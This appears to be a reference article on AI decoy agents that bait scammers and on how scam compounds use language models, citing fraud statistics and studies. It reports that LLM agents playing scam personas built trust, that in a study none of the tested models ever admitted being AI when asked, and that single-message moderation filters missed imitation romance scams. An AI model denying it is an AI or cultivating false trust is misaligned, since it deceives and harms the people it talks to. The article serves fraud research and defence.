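# Automated defenders against automated scammers in conversation

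## Who the two sides are and what they compete for

Automated scam defence is the use of software to answer, question or deceive people who commit fraud by phone, email or chat. Banks, phone companies, phone makers and security researchers run such systems. The newer ones use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and can keep a conversation going for days. Criminals use the same models to write to their targets, so some conversations may have software on both sides.

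*The Imitation Game* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes what may be a conversation between an automated defender and an automated scammer. The defender, a program called LURE, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to pose as a customer on the messaging app Telegram. It wrote to accounts selling paid video sex chat, a trade in a legal grey area that criminals also use for impersonation and blackmail. In one case, an account that Telegram labels as a bot replied with the steps for ordering: choose a video session, pick a woman, pay, and send a contact number. Then the messages became less formal and more personal, and a photograph of a woman arrived. Yao and colleagues could not tell whether a person had taken over or a language model was now writing.

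Both sides needed to keep the chat going, the seller until the customer paid and the researchers until the seller shared a payment method, such as a QR code or a cryptocurrency wallet address. The researchers had set LURE to stop at that point and never bought anything, so only one side could get what it wanted.

### Terms

An *agent* is software that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing each message or action based on what came before. A *scam agent* is an AI system that carries on some or all of a scam conversation for the criminal. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams that lead into fake investments, draws on 34 interviews with insiders from late 2024 into 2025. All 34 reported using ChatGPT daily, but the operators worked by copy and paste. Automation was still at the pilot stage, with model-written greetings and small tests of many chats in parallel.

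A *decoy agent* (also called a scambaiter or baiting agent) poses as a potential victim to occupy a scammer or draw out information. A *screening agent* answers an unknown caller, asks who is calling and why, and passes the answer to the phone's owner. *Fraud triage* means sorting incoming requests, calls or payments into those to allow, question, refuse or pass to a human. A *mule account* is a bank account through which criminals move stolen money, often in the name of someone who doesn't know what it is for. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) points out that criminals recruit these account holders with job offers and romance scams, so the owner of a mule account may be a victim too.

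### The money

Two US agencies publish annual totals of reported losses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that reported fraud losses for 2025 were $15.9 billion, from 3 million reports, up from a little over $12 billion the year before. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives $20.9 billion, based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

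Adding these totals would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from the FBI's complaint center. The FBI figure also covers all internet crime, including ransomware and data breaches; online fraud accounts for $17.7 billion of it. Both totals are surely too low. The FTC cites research finding that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Allowing for underreporting, the FTC estimates that the true cost for 2024 could be as high as $195.9 billion.

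How much of this involved AI is harder to estimate. The FBI labeled 22,364 complaints "AI related," with $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total. Victims who didn't notice the AI wouldn't have reported it, so the real share could be much larger.

The scammers are often organised businesses. Cryptocurrency investment fraud caused the largest losses in the FBI's report, at $7.2 billion, and the bureau attributes it largely to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams.

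### Why this is not a negotiation

A scammer and a decoy have no possible deal that both would prefer to walking away. When two people haggle over a used car, by contrast, there is usually a price that both prefer to no sale. The scammer gains only if the target pays, and a decoy never will. The decoy's operator hopes to get a working account number, and giving one up is only a loss to the scammer once a bank hears of it.

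Money is the most visible stake, but the two sides also compete for time, information and access. Time a scammer spends with a decoy can't be spent on a victim. According to economic analyses cited in *Beyond the Prank* (2026), a study of people who bait tech-support scammers, scammers rely on gullible people to identify themselves by replying, and baiters disrupt this by replying too. The scammer also collects the target's age, habits and bank balance, while the decoy tries to learn which accounts and websites the scammer uses. Access can mean remote control of a computer, a bank login or, on the phone, just getting the owner to pick up.

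The conversation continues only because the scammer is mistaken, or at least unsure, about who is replying. The main contest is therefore over recognition: the decoy has to pass for a victim, and the scammer has to tell victims from decoys without too much effort. Satyam and colleagues note that the scammer's two possible errors differ in how much harm they do to the scammer. Dropping a real victim loses one payment, while trusting a decoy wastes time and can also expose a mule account that the scammer must then replace. The defender risks losing an email identity, which is not much use once scammers have recognised it as a decoy.

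### The stages of a scam

In a scam conversation, the scammer tends to build trust, then introduce a hook, make a request and finally give the payment details. Satyam and colleagues build their formal game on this sequence. A quick scam can go through all four steps in minutes. The FTC (2026), in a release on imposter scams, describes a common version that starts with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, and then persuades people to move their money to "protect" it. Here the bank's name creates trust, the alert is the hook, the request is to move the money, and the details of where to send it come last.

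Long scams show the stages more clearly. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes Chatterbox, a decoy agent built for pig butchering scams, in which the scammer spends weeks or months on a friendship or romance to "fatten" the victim for a bogus investment. The paper prints parts of a 28-day exchange between a pilot version of Chatterbox and a real scammer. It began on the social network Truth Social, where the scammer praised posts by the decoy's persona, "Jason", a 53-year-old software engineer. The scammer claimed to be a Ukrainian beautician, sent a selfie and, five days and twelve messages in, proposed moving to WhatsApp or Telegram.

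Daily check-ins about meals and exercise followed. When Jason mentioned going to bed by 23:00, the scammer said they went to bed at around 23:30. The scammer then sent a link to a Bitcoin magazine, casually asked whether Jason had heard of the currency, and offered to teach him. On day 12, after learning what phone Jason had, the scammer pressed him to install a trading app from outside the official app store, but he stalled. The researchers ended the exchange on day 28 without installing anything, and the scammer's last appeals included "I'm very worried about you".

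Almost nothing before day 12 would have helped an investigator. The profile, the selfie and the beautician were easy to invent, and the scammer could abandon them without loss. A fraudulent app or a mule account costs money to replace and gives banks and police something to shut down, so the scammer holds it back until the target looks ready to pay. The scammer must eventually reveal it, because the victim needs somewhere to send the money, and the decoy's whole task is to keep the conversation going until then.

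What comes last in a scam conversation can still come quickly. In the Telegram trade that Yao and colleagues studied, sellers quoted a price almost at once, and conversations ran to a median of three rounds. A decoy there needs a plausible opening line and little backstory, whereas a decoy facing a pig-butchering crew needs a consistent biography and a supply of selfies.

### Where the machines meet

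The operator of a decoy agent already knows that the other party is a scammer, which gives the defender one advantage. Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, evaluated a decoy system that wrote only to email addresses that had turned up in spam traps or on other baiting platforms, so only the scammers had to guess what they were dealing with.

With a screening agent, the defender is the side that has to guess, because the caller knows whether the call is honest and the software that answers does not. The displayed number is little help because callers can falsify it. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) explains that the digital certificates meant to stop this cannot fully authenticate calls that come from abroad or pass through older phone circuits. It puts the US average for 2025 at 2.56 billion robocalls a month, meaning unsolicited calls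 with a recorded or artificial voice. Asking "who is calling?" is enough to expose a recording, which cannot answer, but a scam agent can. Mistakes are also more serious for the defender here than for a decoy's operator, because the rejected caller may be a hospital.

The third place the two sides meet is the bank, where they compete for access to the customer's account. Someone contacts the bank to reset a password or send a payment, and the bank's agent has to decide whether that person is the customer. In 2025 the FBI received about 4,700 complaints about criminals who took over accounts by posing as bank support staff, with losses totaling $359.7 million. Sometimes the person contacting the bank is the real customer but is following a scammer's instructions. Satyam and colleagues observe that the login, device and timing are all legitimate in these cases. The bank therefore has fewer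 technical clues and more reason to ask the customer what the payment is for.

### From recorded clips to language models

People baited scammers by hand long before programs did, whether to waste the scammers' time, gather evidence or entertain an audience. The best-known early automated baiter is Lenny, which dates from 2011 and consists of sixteen audio clips in the voice of a slow, friendly old man with an Australian accent. The program plays the first four clips in order and then loops through the other twelve, waiting each time for 1.5 seconds of silence. It doesn't understand what callers say, but its lines about the man's children, the economy and some ducks outside are vague enough to fit almost any sales pitch. About three quarters of callers realised within two minutes that they were talking to a program, but some calls lasted around an hour.

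In 2017 Netsafe, an online safety organisation in New Zealand, did something similar for email with Re:scam, which answered scammers from fixed templates. The second version of Re:scam used a language model to vary the victims it played. Using a model removed the main weakness of templates, which have to be vague because they cannot respond to what the scammer wrote.

The purpose changed as the technology did. The comparison of systems by Siadati and colleagues shows that Netsafe judged Re:scam largely by how much of the scammers' time it wasted. More recent projects count how often the scammer reveals information. Lenny could have obtained such information only by luck, since it cannot ask which account to send the money to.

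### What kind of evidence exists

Some studies test automated systems on real criminals. The system that Siadati and colleagues evaluated started 2,638 email conversations and received replies in 1,285 of them. Scammers disclosed payment details in roughly 32% of the conversations with replies. This is the best evidence of how criminals behave when their own money is at risk, but it is weaker evidence about machines because a human reviewed every message before it was sent, as was also the case for LURE.

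In other studies, a person or program plays the scammer. Siadati and colleagues summarise a test in which a decoy system by Charnsethikul and colleagues tried to get a shipping address from simulated Amazon refund scammers. It succeeded 68% of the time, against 50% for a language model without the added dialogue structure. A pretend scammer loses nothing by giving up an address, so the difference between the two designs is more informative than either rate.

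Simulations are the only setting where both sides are reliably automated. In *Bot Wars Evolved*, by Basta and colleagues, one language model plays the scammer and another plays the victim, and together they write the whole dialogue. The simulations by Satyam and colleagues contain no dialogue. Their scammer reacts to green, yellow and red signals that represent how suspicious the other party seems. Simulations can explore situations that nobody has yet observed, but their results depend on how the designers expect a scammer to act, or how the language models portray one.

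The research literature contains very little on automated defenders meeting automated scammers in the wild. The Telegram case comes closest to a documented encounter, but nobody knows whether both sides were still automated after the opening messages. In late 2026, Satyam and colleagues still called the agent-to-agent setting largely unexplored. Such encounters may not be rare, though. If every insider in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* was using ChatGPT daily by 2025, some of the "human" scammers in the field studies were probably pasting in a model's replies, and a decoy's transcript would look the same either way.

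## How scam operations automate their conversations

A scam that runs for weeks is mostly ordinary chat. Scammers have to find people, learn whether they have money and make small talk with them every day before bringing up an investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* gives the most detailed account of who does this work and how much of it language models have taken over. Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, along with five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

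### Who does which part of the work

The insiders described three stages: finding targets, building trust and taking the money.

To find targets, workers open social media and dating accounts, often with identities bought for $70 to $100, and send "wrong number" messages or other casual greetings. One worker had to learn each person's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue. Operators drop people who have little money, seldom reply or keep expressing doubts, and move the rest to an encrypted app.

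Workers spend weeks or months building trust, following playbooks that cover what to say, how to handle objections and how to keep a persona consistent. One trafficking survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask about the details. The "Ukrainian beautician" who wrote to the decoy agent Chatterbox may have had the same origin.

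Once the victim trusts the persona, the worker passes the conversation to a senior specialist. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described systematic hand-offs. One low-level worker didn't know how the victims lost their money, because another team always took over before then. The specialist brings the victim onto a fake trading platform, shows invented profits, and often lets the victim withdraw a little money before pressing for much larger sums. A copy of the platform can cost little more than $200.

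The researchers mapped the staff of one division in Myanmar, with about 300 people, using floor plans drawn by trafficking victims and figures confirmed by the division's personnel department. About 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. The other 13% took the money, laundered it, ran the technology or managed everyone else. The paper's summary generalizes this finding to scam labour as a whole, but one division is not enough evidence for that. Still, the finding shows why automation would appeal to the people in charge, since most of their workforce is there to type messages.

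| Stage | Main tasks | Who does it | What language models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Mass messages, first questions, dropping poor prospects | Low-level workers | Vary the greetings; in some operations, bots send them |
| Building trust | Daily chat for weeks or months | Low-level workers | Translate, adjust tone, draft replies |
| Taking the money | Fake platform, pressure to invest, invented fees | Senior specialists | Little; insiders considered it too critical to delegate |

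### What the workers use AI for

The 34 insiders who discussed AI, all daily users of ChatGPT, described three main uses for it. ChatGPT translated messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Cantonese. It rewrote rough drafts in a chosen style, such as that of an upper-class professional. It drafted replies after the worker pasted in the victim's latest messages or the whole chat. One worker who spoke no English preferred it to Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones. Scam operations also routinely used face-swapping software for the short video calls that some victims demand as proof.

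Nobody described software that ran the whole trust-building stage alone. Some operations used bots for the greeting, and a person took over when the target replied. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model's output.

Researchers can learn a lot from former workers about scam operations that employ many people, but little about fully automated ones, which would leave few people to interview. Most of the other evidence agrees with the former workers' accounts. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber of TD Bank demonstrated software that specialist criminal groups sell to scam compounds. One app, Editone, suggests replies based on a victim's profile and a made-up persona. Another tracks how far each victim has progressed and sets workers a daily quota of people to contact. In *Research reveals how criminal gangs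 are using AI to improve financial scams*, Witts (2026) reports that Huber stressed that these tools help a worker write the most effective reply and do not automate the scam.

OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, found the same habits among the groups it banned. These groups, including a scam network apparently in Cambodia, were adding AI to their existing routines rather than building new ones around it. In a separate account of scam operations, OpenAI wrote that most scammers' requests were for fairly simple tasks such as translation. One centre, probably in Myanmar, also used ChatGPT to draw up schedules and assign desks and dormitory places, and some of its operators asked about the criminal penalties for online scams.

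At least one documented scam network has gone beyond copy and paste. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Its operators wrote some prompts by hand and also ran an automated chatbot to draw the targets in. OpenAI calls this unusual, but it can observe only accounts on its own services, so its reports would not include a group that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

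### A week of texting with a person and a machine

In early 2025, the same researchers built an agent to test whether a model could do the trust-building stage without a worker to paste its replies. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to text with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was the agent, but the researchers didn't tell the volunteers this until the end. Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished.

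The agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and OpenAI's GPT-4o mainly for summaries. Each morning it received a persona, an agenda for the day, summaries of earlier days and the last 20 messages. It split long replies into short messages, added small typos, waited before answering and went offline at night. If a chat went quiet, a second model assessed whether the volunteer would welcome another message, and if so, the agent checked in. The human partners had similar personas and the same general instructions, based on scammers' playbooks. All conversations stayed platonic.

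On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46% agreed when the agent asked and 18% when the person did. On questionnaires scored from 1 to 5, the volunteers' trust averaged 3.78 for the agent and 3.31 for the person (Greenberg, 2026, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*). A gap that large would be unlikely if the volunteers trusted both equally (p = 0.007). The agent's lead was clearest on emotional trust and feeling connected. On reliability, meaning whether the partner would keep a promise, the difference could have been chance (p = 0.076).

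The trust result is fairly convincing for a study of this size, because each volunteer rated both partners. The app result is weaker. About ten of the 22 volunteers agreed to the agent's request and about four to the person's, and how surprising that gap is depends on how many people agreed to both. If all four also agreed to the agent's request, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. If two of the four agreed only to the person's, that rises to about 11%.

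The two requests also differed, because the researchers wanted to avoid making volunteers suspicious with identical ones. The person recommended a puzzle game, while the agent asked the volunteer to try a productivity app that, Greenberg reports, it claimed to have coded itself. Trying a friend's own program is a favour, unlike downloading a game, so some of the difference in results may come from the request. Neither request involved money, and someone who installs a free app for a new friend might still refuse to send that friend $10,000.

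The human partners weren't real scammers either. The researchers described the person to Greenberg as an expert in romance scams, but according to the paper, the human partners came from a university and had six hours of training over two days. A worker in a compound has months of practice and may face violence for missing a quota, so the result doesn't show that an agent would beat working scammers. The volunteers came from a university community and its contacts, so they were probably more used to technology than most targets. The required 15 minutes a day also made the task easier, since a real target can stop replying, especially at the start.

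The agent's constant availability may have been part of its advantage. Volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages. It answered within minutes, kept asking questions and never had other work to do. One volunteer called it "a very good listener". It also made mistakes that should have given it away as automated, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself twice, but it avoided detection by apologising for being forgetful.

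According to Greenberg, only one volunteer worked out during the week that a partner was a machine. After the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. The researchers attributed this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as obvious once the outcome is known. That could explain why the volunteers felt they should have known, but not why they chose correctly. They must have noticed a difference between the two partners, but during the week they had no reason to ask whether either was a machine. A victim who believes in a new romance also has no reason to ask.

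The researchers asked three companies' models, playing the persona, five direct questions such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the models ever admitted to being an AI. By mid-2026 this had changed somewhat. In a retest that Greenberg describes, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 admitted it when the other person called the deception unethical and demanded an answer. When simply asked, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of conversations and Claude never did. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted it in either case.

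### Why filters missed the conversations

Companies that offer language models also offer filters that developers can use to catch harmful messages. The researchers tested three of them: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation tool and Google's Perspective. For ethical reasons, they used 250 imitation romance scams written by GPT-4.1 instead of sending real scam chats to the companies. Each dialogue covered seven days, with 30 to 50 messages a day, and stopped before anyone asked for money. Human experts checked 40% of the dialogues. A dialogue counted as flagged if the filter flagged at least one message.

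OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance scams, Llama Guard 2.0% and Perspective 1.6%. The researchers read the flagged messages and found that every one was harmless, so they put the true detection rate at zero. OpenAI's filter, for example, had classed a line about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment.

Llama Guard did much better on other scams, flagging 97.6% of imitation tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands, and 75.6% of online shopping scams. The other two filters flagged none of either kind, but their makers designed them mainly to find abusive language. The test shows that a filter reading one message at a time can't recognize a scam from a message like "Don't forget to have lunch". A system that looks at the whole conversation might still work, and the researchers recommend building one that watches for patterns such as intimacy that grows quickly and is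 followed by talk of finance.

Anthropic told Greenberg that it had since added fraud detection, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of its simulated romance scam conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers complete scams, including the appeal to invest. If a human specialist takes over before money comes up, the company running the model may see only weeks of friendly chat.

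### Voice calls

Automated dialling long predates language models. In ComNews' *Как ИИ масштабирует телефонное мошенничество в России* (2026), the AI architect Evgeny Orlov points out that ordinary telephone equipment can call a thousand numbers at once. He argues that the purpose of these calls is to find the few people who pick up and don't immediately hang up, not to deceive anyone. A speech agent could then take over. It converts the person's speech into a form a language model can process, generates a reply and speaks it. Researchers have built experimental agents that can carry on a scam call over many turns.

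Artificial voices in scam calls are now hard to recognise. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people in the US to judge whether the voices in 16 clips of scam calls, each 10 to 15 seconds long, were AI or human. A commercial speech program had produced eight of the clips, and two men had recorded the other eight from the same scripts. Listeners were right 37.5% of the time. The researchers call this worse than guessing, but listeners could also answer "unsure", which counted as wrong, so the score can't fairly be compared with a coin flip. A better measure is how much more often listeners said "AI" about the artificial clips than about the human ones, and by that measure they could barely tell the two apart.

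The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. The listeners who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes, about 41% of the total, still got an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong. Listeners took pauses and "um"s as signs of a real person, although the researchers had written the same hesitations into both versions. They often thought flat or very clear voices were artificial, including real ones. People who rely on these cues could therefore mistake an honest caller with a monotonous voice for an AI, or a well-made scam agent for a person.

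These were recordings, so listeners couldn't interrupt or ask questions. In a live call, timing is still a clue that a voice is automated. Stone (2026), in *AI Voices Now Talk Like People. How to Beat the Scam Calls*, notes that most AI voices wait until the other person stops talking, pause, and then answer. Lenny, the recorded old man of 2011, worked in much the same way. This clue may not last. In October 2026 the payments company Block announced Dessa, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time, so it can laugh, interrupt or say "mm-hm" while someone else is speaking. At the time, it was a research preview that the public couldn't use.

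There is much less evidence of speech agents in real fraud than the technology would suggest. The FBI reports losses of more than $5 million in 2025 from "distress" scams, in which criminals imitate the voice of a relative in trouble. This is evidence of voice cloning, but a person may still have been choosing the words. Insiders from the compounds also described human workers using altered faces and voices on short video calls. None of these sources documents a real scam call that software ran from beginning to end.

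### What the FBI count measures

The best-known number for AI in fraud has the same problem. The FBI received 22,364 "AI related" complaints in 2025, with $893 million in losses. They were 2.2% of all the complaints it received that year. The bureau adds this label to complaints about any type of crime if they contain information about AI. Its 2025 report was the first to list these losses separately, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so there is no earlier figure to compare them with.

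Investment scams account for $632 million of the total, or about 70%. The FBI says that scammers use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target, but it also counts fake videos of celebrities and company heads under this heading. The same label would cover a complaint about a video of a fake billionaire, one about a chatbot that texted for a month, and possibly one about a bogus fund that advertised an AI trading program. The count therefore doesn't show how many people talked to a scam agent.

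It also depends on what victims noticed. AI came up in 6% of investment complaints and under 3% of romance complaints, while all 34 insiders who discussed AI used it every day. The FBI takes the gap between $632 million and total investment losses of over $8 billion as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That is probably true, but the gap would also exist if most investment scammers worked without AI. The insiders' accounts are better evidence for the FBI's point, though they come from one region and one kind of scam.

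### What changes for a defender

A worker in a scam compound already handles dozens of conversations at once, and some operations have tested software that writes to several victims in parallel. An AI agent isn't limited by one person's typing and attention, so each fake victim a defender creates takes up a smaller share of the scammer's workload. Ten fake victims might fill much of one worker's day, but they would hardly matter to a program with ten thousand open chats.

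Automation also lets scam operations pursue targets for longer. A worker who spends 28 days on someone like Chatterbox's "Jason" has lost time that could have gone to a real victim. An agent can make small talk for 28 days, or for a year, at little extra cost, so stalling hurts the operation much less while only software is replying. People who are slow to trust also lose some of their protection, because a scammer no longer has to give up on them to meet a quota.

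Software could also screen targets more systematically. Workers already collect a person's job, city, daily routine and investment experience before the team decides whether to continue. An agent could ask every target the same questions, store the answers and revisit them weeks later. This would make it easier to catch a decoy whose savings or working hours change between conversations, or one that always has a reason not to install the app. Nothing in the insiders' accounts shows that compounds run such checks against decoys today, but workers already keep the records the checks would need.

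If operations automate, they may also become harder to find. Erin West, a former California prosecutor who now leads the anti-scam group Operation Shamrock, told Greenberg that the compounds are the main way to see what these groups do, and that the same work could move to "somebody's two-bedroom apartment". Investigators would have fewer buildings to raid and former workers to interview, and would depend more on what the scammers reveal in conversation.

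Automation does least to increase the capacity of the senior specialist. As long as a person handles the money, that person's time remains scarce, and automating the earlier chats would send them more targets. The operation would then have more reason to check targets carefully just before the hand-off. A decoy that passes this check takes up the time of one of the scammers' most skilled people, at the stage where the victim has to be told where to send the money.

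## How scam-baiting agents work and what they achieve

Chatterbox, the decoy agent behind "Jason" and his Ukrainian beautician, is the best-documented system of its kind. Spokoyny and colleagues built it at the University of California, San Diego, ran it for seven weeks in the summer of 2025, and published its design in detail, including the excuses it makes. Other decoy systems follow much the same steps.

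### Finding a scammer

Chatterbox waits for scammers to write first. The researchers invented 37 people, aged from their thirties to their seventies, and opened accounts for them on Truth Social and Bluesky. Software checked the accounts for messages every few minutes during waking hours. During roughly 15% of these checks, it also liked a popular post, followed a suggested account or did something similar to make the accounts look used and help scammers find them.

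Over the seven weeks, 4,725 scammer accounts made contact. A person looked through the new messages and answered some with a stock greeting such as "Hi, nice to meet you". The researchers had conversations with 568 of the accounts.

The email system that Siadati and colleagues evaluated sent the first message, to addresses that scammers had already used. This is quicker than waiting for scammers to write, but scammers abandon addresses, and about half of those that never answered were already inactive when the decoy wrote to them. First messages that got a reply averaged 226 characters, compared with 551 for those that didn't, so length may also affect the response.

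Apate.ai, a Sydney company that grew out of research at Macquarie University, runs voice agents that act as decoys for phone scammers. When the network of TPG Telecom, an Australian phone company, flags an incoming call as high-risk, it can send the call to one of these agents instead of the customer. *Apate.ai use case* (2025), a short case study from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, describes this arrangement.

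Apate also keeps its own phone numbers for scammers to find, as its founder, Dali Kaafar, describes in a June announcement by the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CommBank, 2025). The bank uses the information that the agents collect.

A diverted scam call never reaches the customer it was meant for, whereas a call to one of Apate's own numbers only takes up the scammer's time. But the phone company can't be sure that a caller it diverts is a scammer. GSMA reports 98% accuracy in detecting scam traffic, and a procedure that restores wrongly diverted calls in under 20 seconds. If the 98% means that 2% of diverted calls were honest, several thousand honest callers reached a bot first.

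### Inventing a victim

Since scam workers keep notes on their targets, a decoy has to give consistent answers for weeks. Each Chatterbox persona has a common name and lives in a large American city, which makes it unlikely to match a real person. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the other details, including height, family, work history, finances, hobbies and favourite shows, and these facts never change during a conversation.

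Under other instructions, the persona is lonely and trusting, opens up gradually, and writes short messages in imperfect grammar. It also refuses to answer trivia questions, presumably because a chatbot would answer them too well.

The model had more trouble with time than with the details of its persona's biography. In early trials it wrote "good morning" in the evening, talked about weekend plans in the middle of the week and resumed a chat after several days without apologising for the delay. The researchers fixed this by adding the persona's local time to each message and giving the persona ordinary working hours and mealtimes.

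Kaafar says Apate's agents vary in gender, age and tone, and that the company tuned them with Australian slang and humour.

### Writing and checking the replies

For each reply, Chatterbox gives a language model the decoy's persona, the conversation so far and a set of instructions. Other models turn the scammer's photos and voice notes into text so the decoy can respond to them, for example by complimenting a selfie. Chatterbox then holds the reply in a queue for a random time before sending it.

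The researchers first tried models from OpenAI and Meta. Because of their safety training, these models often refused to give out invented personal details or do what the scammer asked. Their messages were also long and unnatural, and some scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI. The researchers switched to two freely downloadable Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and later Kimi K2, which followed the instructions better. Models still sometimes wrote both sides of the chat or added a comment about whether the reply was appropriate, so the researchers made the model fill in a fixed form with room for one message.

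People still supervise the conversations. For the published results, a researcher had to approve the first ten exchanges with each new contact. After that, Chatterbox could reply alone, but a person had to check the conversation after every ten further messages from the scammer and approve any selfie or move to another app. The model cost $72.61 for a month at peak use, not counting the supervisors' time, the phones and the SIM cards.

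The email system was simpler, sending one prompt to a ChatGPT-based model and showing the suggested reply to a human operator. For the first 120 days, operators reviewed the replies but generally sent them as written. For another 34 days, operators could edit the replies, and they left 69% unchanged.

### Requests the agent cannot meet

Sooner or later a scammer asks a decoy for something that only a person could provide. With Chatterbox, the earliest such request was usually to change apps. In 63% of conversations the scammer wanted to leave the social network, often for WhatsApp but sometimes for Telegram or Signal. (This figure and the Chatterbox results below leave out conversations of fewer than ten turns.)

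Chatterbox can use only WhatsApp, and its instructions use this limit to get more contact details from scammers. The persona asks which apps the scammer uses and collects at least one other username or phone number before insisting on WhatsApp, with an excuse such as a forgotten password or a phone with no storage left. Many scammers accepted this.

The persona asked for the scammer's number and wrote first, never giving out its own. The researchers had only eight WhatsApp accounts, so every persona called Alex shared one, and this approach let the software keep track of which Alex the scammer knew. If a scammer already chatting with one Alex on WhatsApp asked a second Alex to move there, the system dropped the second conversation.

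Scammers asked for a selfie in 20% of conversations. The researchers had prepared four pictures for each persona. They masked the faces in real amateur photos and had an image model fill in invented ones, then used a second model to produce more pictures of each invented face. Chatterbox sent photos only on WhatsApp, where it met 84% of the requests. Across all platforms, it sent a selfie in 9.4% of conversations.

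Chatterbox could not make a video call, record a voice message or produce a screenshot, so scammers who insisted on any of these got only excuses. Some scammers were clearly suspicious. One said there were many fake people around and asked, "are you a real person?" Others used "alaye", a code word that Nigerian scammers use to recognise each other and avoid wasting time. Chatterbox replied that it didn't know the word, which is what a real victim would have said.

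A voice agent has less time to invent an excuse, but it can always stall by acting slow. *靠装傻把骗子聊到破防，这家公司的员工把“挨骂”当KPI* (宁, 2026) describes a demonstration call in which a supposed internet technician tells Apate's "Angelina" to download some repair software. Angelina takes 30 seconds to remember where the router is, loses the browser window, complains about the download speed and her car payments, and goes to get a glass of water. After six minutes she still hasn't downloaded the software. These delays are believable because real customers do all of these things.

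A request for payment gives the decoy the chance it needs to collect account details from the scammer. The Chatterbox persona, which is eager to invest but bad with technology, offers to start with a small sum, asks exactly where to send it, and then reports that the payment didn't work. The scammer may then offer another account, which the decoy also records. The persona refuses to buy gift cards because bank transfers and cryptocurrency are easier to trace.

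### How often scammers give up an account

In the email study, scammers gave payment details in 466 of the 2,638 conversations that the decoy opened, or 17.7%. Siadati and colleagues report a disclosure rate of about 32% in their summary, but that rate covers only conversations that the scammer answered. Multiplying it by the 48.7% reply rate gives 15.5%, which is too low because the paper uses two counts of answered conversations: 1,285 for the reply rate and, judging by the arithmetic, 1,468 for the disclosure rate. One passage also puts the number of disclosures at 509 instead of 466, which would make the rate 19% of conversations opened.

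A defender who writes to six known scam addresses can expect to get about one account number. Excluding addresses that were already dead raises the rate to about 23%, so fresher lists would help. The defender's side sent about 20 messages for each disclosure, and a person reviewed every one. That workload explains why the operators would want to automate the review too.

The results give some support for sending the model's replies unedited. The disclosure rate per conversation opened was 17.8% when operators sent the replies as written and 17.3% when they could edit them. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since the prompts changed over the five months and experts sometimes wrote replies by hand. Still, if editing had been essential, the rate without it should have been clearly lower.

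Disclosures came faster with editing, after an average of 3.8 days instead of 8.9. The median hardly differed, at 3.2 days with editing and 3.3 days overall. The difference in averages came from the slow cases, and a 34-day trial may have been too short for those to finish.

The decoys repeated phrases like "let me know where to send the money" across conversations, a weakness that scammers could learn to exploit. A scammer who had met two of the system's ten identities might recognise the wording. A real victim is also less likely to be so keen to get the account number.

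Some of the scammers' replies may have been automatic. About 12% of their replies arrived within a minute, but only 1.3% took between one and five minutes. People's reply times don't usually have such a gap. Probably nobody typed the fastest replies, but some of them may have been automatic acknowledgements or delivery notices, so they don't prove that a language model was writing.

An account number is much better evidence of success than a long chat, but 466 disclosures may not mean 466 different accounts, since a gang can give the same one to many targets. The operators passed what they learned to law enforcement and financial institutions, including through FS-ISAC, a network banks use to share information about threats. Siadati and colleagues don't report how many accounts the banks closed, how quickly, or whether any victim's payment was stopped in time.

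Chatterbox's conversations were longer and less productive. They averaged 44 messages over 7.8 days, and the longest ran to 487 messages over 46 days. A cryptocurrency address appeared in 2.9% of them and a Cash App account in 3.7%, typically after 70 messages or more. Counting links, email addresses, phone numbers and revealing images as well, 17% of conversations produced something useful. The email system's 17.7% is not comparable, because it counts only payment details and includes conversations that nobody answered.

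Of the conversations that moved to WhatsApp, 37% contained something useful. Moving there may help, but the scammers who moved were probably more committed.

In one transcript, a scammer sent the decoy a message in Chinese, apparently meant for a chatbot, that translates as "I like sincere, meaningful ways of communicating, please improve this sentence". So language models were writing the decoy's messages and polishing the scammer's, with at least one person still between them.

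### Does it help to steer the model?

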